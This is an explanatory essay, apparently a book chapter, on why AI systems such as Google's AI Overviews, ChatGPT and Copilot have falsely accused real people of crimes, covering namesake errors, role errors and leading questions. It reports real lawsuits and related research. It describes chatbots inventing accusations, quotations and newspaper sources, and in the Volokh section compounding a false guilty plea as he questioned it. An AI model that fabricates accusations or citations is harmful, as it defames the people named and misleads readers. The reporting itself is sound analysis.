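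MacIsaac said that the text had drawn on online articles about another man with the same surname. If so, the match was looser than in Battle's case, since only the surname was the same. This could have happened because systems cut articles into passages. At some point after its first paragraph, a court report about any Mr MacIsaac will refer to him only as "MacIsaac", and a passage from there can match a search for the fiddler. MacIsaac is also a common surname in that part of Canada.

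However, this explanation comes from MacIsaac, and Google did not answer reporters' questions about the lawsuit. The pages Google's system retrieved would show whether the surname alone brought the other man's case into the results or whether something else, such as a shared region, contributed.

MacIsaac's case shows that these accusations can also happen to well-documented people. Decades of reviews, interviews and concert listings about him are online. A system that searched for his name must have had plenty of true material, yet it still produced a false criminal record. Abundant information protects someone only if the system uses it to reject what doesn't fit. For example, it could reject the conviction because none of the articles about the convicted man mentions a violin.

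Unlike Walters's case, this one also involved a reader who believed the text and acted on it. MacIsaac filed a claim in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, for $1.5 million according to Turtle Island News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. He argued that the AI Overview was defectively designed and that Google should have known it could give untrue information.

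MacIsaac then dropped the case, filing a notice of discontinuance on 29 July (The Canadian Press, 2026). Neither he nor Google immediately responded to requests for comment. The notice doesn't show whether he settled, ran out of money or patience, or was told by a lawyer that he would lose, and it isn't a finding that the summary was accurate. No court tested his claims, and the best evidence that the First Nation had been misled is its own apology.

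### Whether the names have to match

Two cases involving companies suggest that a system can mix up its subjects with even less to go on.

Of the two cases, that of the Munich publishers is closer to a namesake error. Two Overviews, which appeared on 20 and 26 January 2026 after searches that included the word for "scam", falsely linked the publisher to other firms. The names of the publisher's online shop and one of those firms both contain the German word for "publisher" and end in the same number. A person would tell the names apart at a glance because they are otherwise different, but they overlap about as much as "Ashley MacIsaac" does with the name of another MacIsaac.

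The second Overview linked the two firms with "auch bekannt als" ("also known as"), which falsely presented them as one firm with two names. The first listed several businesses' names in brackets and accused the publisher of often changing its name to avoid identification. That accusation may well have come from treating several firms as one, which makes their different names look like aliases and the business look dishonest. Google argued that customers in online forums had complained about changes to the publisher's names and web addresses, so the accusation may have had some other basis, but LG München I found none in the linked pages.

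The second Overview falsely stated that the publisher billed people for business listings and "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many of them could not remember. The judges concluded that this accusation recognisably came from an article on a law firm's website, which warned about another company, not the publisher. UTS (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, adds that the other company is suspected of illegal practices. The system therefore retrieved a page about the wrong company and presented its contents as if they were about the publisher.

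Some of the material in the Overviews did concern the publisher itself. Google submitted a series of bad reviews of the company that complained about undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly customer service. The court held that unverified reviews by strangers didn't prove the claims, and that Google had to prove them. It therefore treated several statements as untrue for the purposes of the case, without finding that no customer had ever had such trouble. The court had better evidence on the link to the other firms, because the publishers' side gave a sworn statement that Google did not answer with anything specific. Most likely, the Overviews mixed ordinary complaints about one company with serious accusations against another. The complaints may have made the two easier to confuse, since both sets of pages were about subscriptions and unanswered phones.

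The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced much the same text. The Overviews later changed and began warning users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google told the court that a machine-learning revision had removed the old wording. The judges were not reassured, because the texts vary from one search to the next and the old wording could return.

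Google has said it will appeal, Tech Times reported on 12 June (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). A spokesperson told Xpert.Digital (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026) that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and not the way AI Overviews work in general. The appeal will presumably focus on who is responsible for the text. It is unlikely to change the account of where the text came from, unless Google produces a page that links the firms.

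Google confused the solar company Wolf River Electric with companies that share no part of its name. In April 2022, Minnesota's attorney general announced a lawsuit against other solar companies. In September 2024, Wolf River employees found that Google was falsely telling people that the attorney general was suing their firm.

The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) goes through the four sources that Google listed. It contains one side's allegations in a lawsuit, but it quotes the output at length, and anyone can compare the quotations with the cited pages.

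| Source that Google cited | What the complaint alleges about it |
|---|---|
| A *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees for solar panels | Does not report any lawsuit by the attorney general against Wolf River |
| A customer review on Angie's List | Contains nothing about such a lawsuit |
| The attorney general's announcement of April 2022 | Lists ten solar-related parties and never mentions Wolf River |
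| A local radio station's news story about the same lawsuit | Names the companies concerned and never mentions Wolf River |

The complaint states emphatically that Wolf River never appears in the announcement or the radio station's story. For the newspaper article, it denies only that particular claims appear, which suggests that the article did mention the company in some way. If it did, the article would have connected Wolf River with complaints about solar sales in Minnesota. Other pages connected solar sales in Minnesota with a lawsuit, so the summary could have linked the company to the lawsuit through that shared subject. The error would then be less a case of mistaken identity than of a name appearing near other people's wrongdoing.

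A likely reason the search returned pages that don't name the company is that many modern systems retrieve text partly by meaning. They turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The numbers for "wolf river electric lawsuit" are close to those for any report of a lawsuit against a solar company in Minnesota, whatever the company is called. Google doesn't publish enough about its system to confirm that this happened here.

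The false statement also kept changing. One version said Wolf River was "currently facing" a lawsuit. Another falsely stated that the attorney general had sued it in 2022 "along with other solar companies". A third falsely included it among solar lenders that the state had sued, although according to the complaint Wolf River doesn't lend money. "Along with" and "including" introduce the falsehood here, as "However" does in Battle's summary and "also known as" does in Munich. A fact-checker who checked only the rest of each sentence would find a real lawsuit by the attorney general.

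Google may have suggested the word "lawsuit" to the user. The web address of the first search, reproduced in the complaint, appears to show that someone typed only "wolf river" and accepted a suggestion for the rest. Google says its suggestions reflect what other people search for, so a false story about a lawsuit could lead people to search for news of it, and Google could then suggest the same search to others.

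PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Wolf River sued Google on 11 March 2025, after a run of cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers had told the company that they backed out because of what they found on Google. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that four of the company's officers joined the suit because AI Overviews had also named them. The case moved to federal court but seems to have returned to state court. The index page of Reason's *Large Libel Models* series lists a ruling that sent a Minnesota business's suit over Google's AI back to state court because Google had missed a deadline, and this is almost certainly the same case.

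Systems most easily confuse people who share a name, but a similar name, a shared surname, or the same trade in the same state can apparently be enough. MacIsaac's case, if he is right about the cause, suggests that even private individuals with rare full names are at risk.

### Blocking a name

OpenAI once dealt with the problem much more crudely, by stopping ChatGPT from writing certain names. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it reached the name "David Mayer". People soon found other names that caused the same error, and Ars Technica published a list that included Jonathan Turley and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier made false accusations against both men.

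These answers ended abruptly, whereas a model that has learned to decline a question does so in a polite sentence. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface could still get the names. Both facts suggest that ChatGPT had a separate filter that scanned the text for fixed strings of letters and cut it off when it found one.

Such a filter reliably blocks false accusations against Brian Hood, at least under that exact name, but it also blocks every true statement about him and everyone else called Brian Hood. Like the summaries, the filter treated a name as if it belonged to one person. When the name David Mayer was filtered, a teacher with a student of that name could not use ChatGPT to sort the class register. One researcher triggered the filter deliberately by hiding "David Mayer" in faint lettering in an image, and ChatGPT broke off when it tried to read it.

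OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block within days. The other names on the list were still blocked at that point. The company didn't explain who David Mayer was supposed to be. TechCrunch noted that a theatre historian of that name, who died in 2023, had spent years in difficulty because a wanted man had used "David Mayer" as an alias and security lists confused the two. Nobody showed that his case was connected to the filter.

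The revised Overviews in Munich still described the publisher but added that it was not the other firm. This helps the victim far more than saying nothing about them, particularly if the victim is a business or a musician who depends on people looking them up. But the system must first distinguish the two subjects, and in Munich it did so only after the publishers complained.

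## People whose names appear beside other people's crimes

A court reporter's name can appear above hundreds of stories about crimes that the reporter had nothing to do with. According to the proximity explanation, a language model learns which names and crimes appear together better than it learns who did what. When a user asks about the reporter, the model brings up the crimes and describes the reporter as the culprit, because that is the usual role of people in crime stories.

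In a role error, the model describes a person who reported, exposed or investigated a wrong as having committed it. A namesake error requires two people with the same name, but a role error requires only one, and everything published about that person may be true. Unlike an error caused by scarce information, a role error can get worse as more is written about the person. If a reporter covers another fifty trials, for example, the model has fifty more pages on which her name appears beside a crime.

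### A byline above a trial report

Suppose that Marit Oskolund is now a court reporter in Bergen, and that her newspaper prints this under her name:

> By Marit Oskolund. A 48-year-old man from Bergen received three years in prison on Tuesday for defrauding his employer. He admitted the charge and told the court that he was ashamed.

Human readers know from the word "By" that Oskolund wrote the story. The newspaper, like many in Europe, leaves out the defendant's name, so the only full name on the page is the reporter's.

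Every word of this story comes after "Marit Oskolund", so her name is part of the context from which the model learns to predict "prison" and "defrauding". One story makes almost no difference, but after 150, her name is a fairly good sign that such words will follow. If only five other pages, such as a staff profile, describe her as a journalist, the model has trained on 30 pages that link her name to crime for each one that gives her job.

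The opening words of the answer then strongly affect what follows. If it starts "Marit Oskolund is a", the profiles have a large influence because they are written in that form, and the next word will probably be "journalist". If it starts "Marit Oskolund, 48, from Bergen", it resembles a court report, and the natural continuation is a prison sentence she never received.

An answer based on search results can go wrong in much the same way. The system may retrieve a passage from the top of the story that includes both the byline and the first sentence. The model then has to summarise a text about Oskolund that contains one name and one crime.

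### What the experiments found

Models recall best the facts that appear most often in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, a model whose training text is public, at six points during its training, and estimated how often each fact in a test set appeared in that text. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance that the model recalled it correctly (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). But a reporter's name appears beside the crimes she covers far more often than beside a description of her job.

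*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) found that models are biased towards learning which words occur together rather than the facts that connect them. Co-occurrence was stored in the models' middle layers and factual associations in the lower layers. Knowledge of co-occurrence was enough for simple questions but carried over poorly to questions that required reasoning. "Who is Marit Oskolund?" is a simple question, so a model could answer it fluently from co-occurrence alone.

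The study also found that models learned real associations better from text that only implied a fact than from text that stated it outright. Presumably, a model can predict the end of a plain statement just from which words tend to appear together, so training doesn't require it to learn more.

Neither result explains why models name the reporter as the criminal. A closer explanation is "knowledge overshadowing", a term introduced in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The researchers found that a model trained only on true statements still combines them into false ones, because a common pattern crowds out a rarer one that resembles it.

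The group illustrates overshadowing with two greetings, "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Both begin with "Happy", but the first is far more common. Overshadowing occurs if a model given "Happy Groundhog" continues with "Year", as though "Groundhog" weren't there.

To measure the effect, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. This let them control exactly how often each pattern appeared. They made the common pattern 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as frequent as the rare one, and calculated a relative hallucination rate, R. This is the rate at which the model gives the common answer where the rare one is right, divided by the rate at which it gives the common answer where that is right. The results fitted a simple formula:

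R = α log(P/P₀)

P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, multiplying the ratio by a given number always adds the same amount to R. If going from 2:1 to 10:1 added ten percentage points, going from 10:1 to 50:1 would add another ten.

Overshadowing also increased with the length of the whole text relative to the part that distinguishes the rare pattern, a ratio the researchers varied up to 100:1. In Oskolund's story the distinguishing part is the word "By", and a full trial report might have 400 other words. Larger models overshadowed more too. The researchers suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and lose rare details in the process.

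When a model describes a court reporter as a criminal, it is probably following a pattern from crime reporting in general. In most sentences that connect a named person with a fraud trial, the person is the defendant. Reporters' names rarely appear in that context, and the model has to use a small cue to distinguish them from defendants.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on invented facts, such as times and places, written in ordinary language. The formula predicted their hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8%. The effect also seemed to appear in commercial chatbots. When asked who wrote a particular paper on scaling laws, DeepSeek-V3 named someone who wrote a different, much more famous one.

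A program can partly fix this problem by giving more weight to words the model is probably ignoring. It finds them by checking which words barely change the model's prediction when hidden. On a synthetic test of overshadowed facts, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5% in the model Mistral 7B.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would blame a real person for someone else's crime. The researchers say they can't measure the ratios in the training data of closed models such as GPT-4o, or quantify knowledge precisely in large, messy collections of text. The finding about size comes from fairly small models, and it doesn't show whether later training to decline questions or look things up offsets the effect. The research shows that a model can produce a role error from entirely true text, but it doesn't measure how often real chatbots do this.

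### Brian Hood

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in the Australian state of Victoria, once worked for Note Printing Australia, a banknote company owned by the country's central bank. The company became part of a scandal over bribes paid between 1999 and 2004. Hood's lawyers say that he reported the bribes to foreign authorities and was never charged with a crime.

In early 2023, residents started telling Hood that ChatGPT was generating false claims that he had been found guilty in the scandal and had gone to prison (Prakash, 2023, *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*).

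This is a very clear example of a role error, because the scandal was real and Hood was connected with it. If the model had made up a biography for a little-known mayor, it would have been very unlikely to have included the one bribery case in which he had played a part. The error can also be explained without a namesake. Reports about the scandal would have put Hood's name near the words "bribery" and "guilty", since anyone who writes about a whistleblower has to describe what he exposed.

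It is less clear how much the residents' questions contributed. If they typed only Hood's name, the model connected him to the scandal on its own. If they asked what he had done in the bribery case, they made the connection and the model supplied only the role. The role was wrong either way, but the first case would be stronger evidence that asking about a person is enough to cause this kind of error.

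In late March 2023, Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI, giving it 28 days to correct the errors or face what would have been the first known defamation suit over ChatGPT's answers. Hood never took the case to court, and his name was later found to be among those ChatGPT could not write.

### Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, wanted to see how Copilot presented the articles on his culture blog. Its answers falsely described him as a child abuser, a fugitive from a psychiatric hospital and a swindler of grieving widows. All three descriptions were of defendants in cases he had covered, according to Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

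Of all these cases, this one offers the best evidence for the proximity explanation, because the crimes came from separate trials and had little in common except the reporter. If the model had confused him with someone of the same name, the crimes would have come from one person's record. If it had been inventing a crime for a stranger, it would probably not have produced several that he had covered in his own published work.

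One of the false answers that Heise quotes began with "A 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau", placed him in the area around Tübingen and Calw, and went on to describe a confession and remorse. German court reports often introduce an unnamed defendant this way, by age and district. The answer reads like one of those reports with the reporter's name, the only one available, inserted where the defendant's would go.

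Copilot also gave out Bernklau's full address and telephone number, and offered a route planner. This made the error much more dangerous because anyone who believed the accusations also learned where to find him. The contact details also show that Copilot had not confused him with someone else of the same name. Bernklau told the broadcaster SWR that the answers violated his human dignity, Futurism reports.

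Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, gives the proximity explanation in the Nieman Lab article on the case, arguing that because Bernklau spent years reporting from courts, the words most strongly associated with his name are about the crimes he covered. This is an inference, because Thorne had no access to the training data and presumed that it included Bernklau's articles. Copilot also searches the web, so it may have found the articles when Bernklau asked his question. The proximity explanation works either way, but the remedy would be different.

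Thorne applies the same reasoning to Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters had never worked for the foundation, but his show promotes similar aims, and Thorne suggests that this created a statistical link between them. This explanation is much weaker than the one for Bernklau, which accounts for the particular crimes attributed to him. Many people promote gun rights, and one can find some shared subject between almost any two names after the fact. At most, the link explains why the model named someone involved in gun rights.

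Copilot's links don't help explain where the accusations came from. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* describes odd sources, including videos about the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the German national anthem. Only the fourth video was Bernklau's own. But these links seem to belong to an answer that The Decoder's writer got after the story had broken, and that answer correctly reported that an AI system had falsely labelled Bernklau a criminal. They show that Copilot could attach irrelevant links even to an accurate answer.

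Copilot's false accusations against Bernklau disappeared after a data protection official in Bavaria contacted Microsoft, but they returned within days. He also filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges, saying that no real person had written the accusations. Bernklau consulted a lawyer as well. In its terms of service, Microsoft disclaims responsibility for Copilot's answers.

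The web pages about Bernklau were accurate, and the error arose in combining or misreading them, so Microsoft could not fix it by removing a page from the results. As Heise notes, giving Bernklau the newspaper articles that the system had used would not have corrected the system's false conclusion. Thorne thinks a permanent fix would require removing Bernklau's name from his articles, which would deprive a journalist of credit for decades of work. Microsoft instead wrote a fixed reply for questions about the case, which explains the error and states that he is not guilty. This works for Bernklau, but another falsely accused reporter would have to complain before getting a similar fix.

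### James Keene

James Keene, an American author and television producer, did have a criminal conviction. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work for the FBI as a prison informant and gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. A court later convicted the man, and Keene's own conviction was expunged. Keene wrote a memoir about the experience, which became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

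Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews confused him, an informant, with the kind of criminal he had informed on. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) sets out the four statements from May and June 2025 listed in his lawsuit. Two falsely described him as serving life without parole, one for several convictions and the other for murdering three women. A third described him as convicted of drug trafficking, and the last falsely described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina.

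Three of the statements allegedly followed a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth", and the Butner statement allegedly followed a search for whether he was still alive. Neither search mentions a crime, so the accusation is very unlikely to have come from the searches. There was also plenty of information about Keene.

If the allegations are true, proximity explains the errors well. Any account of how Keene became known has to describe another man's crimes, and both men were in prison. A life sentence in a particular town is an odd detail to make up about an author, so it more likely came from text about another prisoner. That prisoner was most likely the man Keene informed on, but confirming this would require comparing the Overviews with the pages Google retrieved.

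Each Overview linked to a Wikipedia page that contained none of the false statements, and one explicitly attributed its false statement to Wikipedia. Google argued that the links helped its case because users could follow them and discover the error. Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago disagreed on 14 September 2026. He reasoned that a citation makes the Overview appear to summarise checkable facts, so many readers will see no need to look further.

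Google also relied on its warning that AI Overviews "may include mistakes". Keene's lawyers had run test searches and seen no warning, and Durkin left that dispute for later. He also did not accept the comparison with Walters's failed suit against OpenAI. The journalist in that case had chosen to use a chatbot, knew that it sometimes made things up and had read several warnings. Someone who looks up a celebrity's net worth on Google, however, expects facts.

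The judge let the claims over the life sentences and Butner go forward, but not the one over drug trafficking, which was close to Keene's real record. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google's system produced the statements.

Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that the problem continued for more than a year after he first told Google about it in May 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He says he complained three times and that Google apologised privately, calling the statements an unknown error by its AI. The false statement about Butner had allegedly reappeared, or was still appearing, in June 2026.

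The other new statements come from overviews in July and September 2026, which allegedly called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and, in one case, added weapons to the conspiracy for which he went to prison. Keene says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin. If he is right, these statements exaggerate his own past, and nothing in them is obviously borrowed from the killer. Google may have largely fixed the mix-up with the killer but not the exaggerations, or Keene's lawyers may have found different examples.

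As a limited public figure, Keene has to meet the stricter standard of fault, which makes his repeated complaints central to the case. The amount he wants is unclear, since the complaint gives a minimum of $2.5 million in one place and what looks like $250 million in another. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October, when Bot Mutiny described it.

### When the accusation is real

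Keene's allegations of exaggeration resemble the claims in two lawsuits that Sergii Grybniak filed in 2026, one against Google and one against X. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, had accused Grybniak of fraud, and the dispute is over what happened to that accusation.

The SEC alleged that Grybniak and his company raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors by selling crypto tokens, failed to register the sale, and misled the buyers. A federal court found that the sale broke the registration rules, but left the fraud allegations undecided because the facts were in dispute. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, no court found that he had committed fraud.

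Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and X's chatbot Grok falsely presented fraud as established by a federal court. To Eugene Volokh, the Grok answer's reference to the SEC seemed quite true, but its reference to a court ruling seemed incorrect. The answer started with "Yes", so the user had probably asked whether Grybniak had committed fraud.

The four men differed in how close they were to the wrongdoing. Bernklau only wrote about it. Hood worked at the company and exposed the wrongdoing there. Keene had committed a different, lesser crime and helped to convict the man who committed the worse one. Grybniak was the accused, and the alleged error was to present an accusation as a court's finding. In each case, the summary would have kept the man's name and the wrongdoing but dropped or changed the words describing his connection to it.

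The further along this scale a case is, though, the less specific its error is to language models. Volokh notes that newspapers face claims like Grybniak's fairly often, because human writers also overstate what a court decided. But hardly any human writer would read a trial report and conclude that the person named in the byline was the defendant.

### Who else should be at risk

Being named beside crimes doesn't fully explain why reporters are the main victims of these errors, because many other people are named there too. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and detectives appear in crime stories throughout their careers. Witnesses appear in fewer, but for many of them a trial is the only thing that has put their names online. The same is true of many crime victims, whose names may appear in every article about a case. Heise warned that the problem could affect lawyers, judges and others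 whose work brings them close to defendants, but gave no example.

The best-known cases only partly fit this prediction. Hood and Keene both gave information to investigators, so they were fairly close to witnesses. Mark Lemley, the law professor whom ChatGPT falsely described as liable for misappropriating trade secrets, had written about that area of law. But none of the best-known cases involves a judge, detective or defence lawyer whom a chatbot blamed for a defendant's crime, though a very large number of people in these jobs must appear in the training data.

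Such cases may exist without having attracted much attention, but there is also reason to expect fewer of them than the simple version of the explanation implies. News stories usually put a judge's role right next to the name, as in "Judge Durkin", and do much the same for detectives and prosecutors, so the name appears with the role as reliably as with the crime. A reporter's byline, by contrast, gives only the word "By", and stories often explain a whistleblower's or witness's role in one sentence and then use only the surname.

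On this version, the risk depends on how often a name appears near a crime and on how clearly and how often the text states the person's role. Victims and witnesses should then be at greater risk than judges, particularly when a search system retrieves a passage from the middle of an article. This is speculative, but it fits the known cases better than proximity alone.

### Why most court reporters seem to have escaped

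Bernklau's case is hard to explain without the proximity of his name to the crimes he covered, but if proximity were enough, we would expect many more of his colleagues to have reported false accusations. Suppose 20,000 journalists worldwide have regularly covered trials, and chatbots falsely accused just 1% of them. That would be 200 victims, nearly all of whom could have written an article about it. The true rate is probably much lower, so something normally protects court reporters.

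Part of the answer is surely that most reporters have profiles, and that newspapers and social media repeatedly describe them as journalists. Another part may be how developers prepare training data. They usually strip menus, advertisements and other clutter from web pages, which can also remove the byline, so that the reporter's name no longer appears beside the crime.

Whether the report names the defendant may matter more than either. British and American newspapers normally name the defendant at the start of a trial report and repeat the surname throughout. A model is then more likely to connect the crime with the defendant than with the reporter, whose name appears once. A German report may identify the defendant only by age and district. This would explain why the best-known case comes from Germany, although a single case could easily be due to chance.

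Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by writing several thousand trial reports with invented bylines, training a small model on them and asking it who each reporter is. Half the reports would name the defendant and half would not, and some reporters would have many more profile pages than others. If the proximity explanation is right, false accusations should rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of trial reports per profile page, and be much more common for reporters whose articles did not name the defendant. If naming the defendant made no difference, the German custom would not explain why Copilot accused Bernklau but did not accuse so many other court reporters.

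## Well-known people and questions that carry an accusation

Chatbots have falsely accused a US senator, a former member of the European Parliament and a law professor who regularly comments in the media. Models' training data includes plenty about all three, and no known namesake or trial report explains the accusations. But in each case, somebody had asked the chatbot about wrongdoing. According to the fourth explanation, the accusation comes from the user's question, which often names the victim as well.

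### Why companies blame the question

AI companies have made this argument in court, where it shifts responsibility from the model to the user. When the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false accusations generated by its AI systems, Google asked the court in Delaware to dismiss the case. It argued that Starbuck had purposely misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" the statements and hadn't named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck's lawyer called this partly "victim blaming".

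Most of the statements allegedly came from Google's Gemma models, which the company publishes for developers to build on. Google distinguishes between these models and its consumer products, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025), who had complained about Gemma herself. The full argument is roughly that a developer tool is for building and testing software, not for looking people up, and that anyone can get an accusation out of it by asking often enough. On this view, the user is responsible for the falsehood, and it is weak evidence of what other people will see.

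OpenAI made a similar argument against Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely described as an accused embezzler. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes a journalist who "pushed" ChatGPT for a response after it declined to give one.

The companies are right that a question's wording matters, but a user chooses the victim only by typing a name. When a user asks for a list of people who committed a particular crime, the model supplies the names.

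### How a question changes the odds

Suppose a user asks, "Has Marit Oskolund been accused of fraud?" In real text, a question like this mostly appears when there is an accusation to report. The question is therefore evidence of an accusation, and it will have some influence on the answer of a model that has learned to continue real text.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much difference this can make:

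odds after the question = odds before × R

R is how many times more often the question appears in text about people who have been accused of fraud than in text about people who haven't. Suppose the model has read almost nothing about Oskolund, and that 1 in 100 such people have been accused, or odds of 1 to 99. If R is 150, the question raises the odds to 150 to 99, which is about a 60% chance that she has been accused. If the model has read hundreds of pages about her that never mention fraud, the odds might start at 1 to 9,999, and the same question would raise the chance to only about 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a well-documented person should be fairly safe from accusation questions.

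R would be higher still for a question that presumes the accusation, such as "What was Marit Oskolund accused of?" But developers train their models to reject false premises, so a finished chatbot should do better than this calculation implies.

When a question asks for a list of names, well-known people are at greater risk than obscure ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. If a user asks for five law professors who have committed fraud, the model is most likely to give the names that appear most often in its training data in connection with law professors. Suppose one professor appears 5,000 times and another 50 times. If the model picks names in proportion, it is a hundred times as likely to pick the first.

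### Names that the user never typed

In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot. Jen King, a researcher at Stanford University, asked it, "Who is a terrorist?" It falsely named her colleague Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician who had served ten years in the European Parliament, according to The New York Times' *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023).

Meta required BlenderBot's users to agree not to trigger offensive statements on purpose (Meta AI, 2022). King's question may well have been a test of the chatbot, but it didn't mention Schaake. It also had plenty of correct answers, so a lack of them can't explain why BlenderBot named her. Schaake wrote on Twitter, in a post collected by the AI Incident Database, that the chatbot had named her rather than Bin Laden or the Unabomber.

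The wording of the answer may help explain why the model named Schaake. It began by saying that this depends on whom you ask, then attributed the false claim to "some governments and two international organizations". Those words came before the name, so they may have made the model more likely to name somebody who appears in text about governments and international bodies. Schaake's career fits that description, since she had also consulted for the Dutch foreign ministry, according to the Daily Dot. This explanation is speculative, and it would apply to thousands of other politicians and diplomats.

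The chatbot also named a colleague of the person asking, which is a surprising coincidence. It would be much less surprising if King had mentioned Stanford or Schaake's work earlier in the conversation. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that BlenderBot gave many people strange answers to this question, and this one became known because it reached a colleague of the victim.

The user's question is better documented in the case of Jonathan Turley, a professor at George Washington University. In 2023 the law professor Eugene Volokh was studying false accusations by chatbots. He asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and added: "please include at least five examples, together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles."

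ChatGPT gave five examples. The fourth falsely stated that a former student had accused Turley of harassment on a trip to Alaska organised by Georgetown University's law school, and quoted a March 2018 *Washington Post* article. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) explains that he has never taught at Georgetown or taken students to Alaska, that nobody has ever accused him of harassment, and that the article doesn't exist.

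The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) reports that three of the five examples appeared to be false and cited nonexistent articles in three newspapers. The Post searched its own archive for the article about Turley and found only one story from that month that mentioned him. In that story, he talked about a former student who had become a lawyer in a prominent case.

Volokh's question explains why the answer was about harassment and contained a quotation. He had asked for at least five examples, and a model that can't produce five real ones can still fill the remaining places with text of the right form. The question doesn't explain why the answer named Turley, but here too the order of the words may help explain it. Georgetown and the year came before the name in the entry, so the model had to continue the words "Georgetown University Law Center (2018) Prof." with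 the name of a law professor. Turley's university is in the same city as Georgetown, and few law professors appear in the news as often as he does.

Some readers who commented on Turley's article described their own experiments, which nobody has verified. One asked ChatGPT which member of Congress beat another in the Capitol, expecting to read about a famous attack from before the Civil War, and got a false story about two present-day congressmen. Another asked it to explain the harassment claims against Turley, and it described a lawsuit that doesn't exist, with a different accuser and no trip to Alaska. If these accounts are accurate, ChatGPT was making up a new story to fit each question rather than repeating one false story about Turley.

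The Washington Post also put Volokh's exact question to two chatbots in early April. The free version of ChatGPT declined to answer. Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, repeated the false claim about Turley and cited, among other sources, a *USA Today* article in which Turley described how ChatGPT had falsely accused him. His denial had put his name beside the accusation in a real newspaper. Bing seems to have misread a true account of ChatGPT's fabrication, much as Copilot misread Martin Bernklau's court reports.

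### Volokh's questions about felonies

Volokh had run other trials a few weeks earlier, which he described in a post on Reason. He asked GPT-4 for newspaper articles about "at least six real crimes committed by real law professors". It gave six, of which at least four seemed to be invented. One falsely said a former dean had been sentenced to prison for tax fraud. Including the answers to the question that produced the story about Turley, at least seven of the eleven entries were apparently false. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but asking for real crimes didn't prevent invented ones.

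Volokh also asked a more open question, "What scandals have involved law professors?", and requested quotations from newspapers. GPT-4 described one real controversy correctly, then falsely accused another professor of harassing a student, with a quotation that Volokh couldn't find anywhere.

Volokh's longest test concerned a man he calls R.R., whom he and a coauthor had publicly accused of a scheme to get court orders by fraud. Volokh asked ChatGPT 3.5, "What was R.R. accused of?" The question assumed only that someone had accused R.R., which was true. ChatGPT described the accusation and added that R.R. had pleaded guilty in 2019, although as far as Volokh knows, nobody prosecuted R.R.

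The false plea grew as the conversation continued:

1. Volokh asked for more about the plea, and ChatGPT added a fine of $50,000 and a promise to cooperate with investigators.
2. He asked for the source. ChatGPT apologised, moved the plea to 2018 and added a second offence.
3. He asked for quotations, and it supplied invented ones from *The Guardian*, Reuters and *The Washington Post*.
4. He asked about the court documents, and it described an indictment in Arizona that named another defendant as well. Volokh found no sign that anyone had indicted that person there either.

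Every detail in these answers seems to be false. Volokh's first question was accurate, but his later ones repeated the false plea from ChatGPT's answer. He was testing the system, but a worried client of R.R. who believed the first answer would have asked similar questions. A user can therefore ask very loaded questions even when the false accusation came from the model.

The post also includes a rough comparison of wordings. In a separate session, Volokh entered only R.R.'s name and got similar false results. A colleague then entered only the name, and her results didn't mention a guilty plea. She suggested that his earlier searches might have influenced his result, and he withdrew that result.

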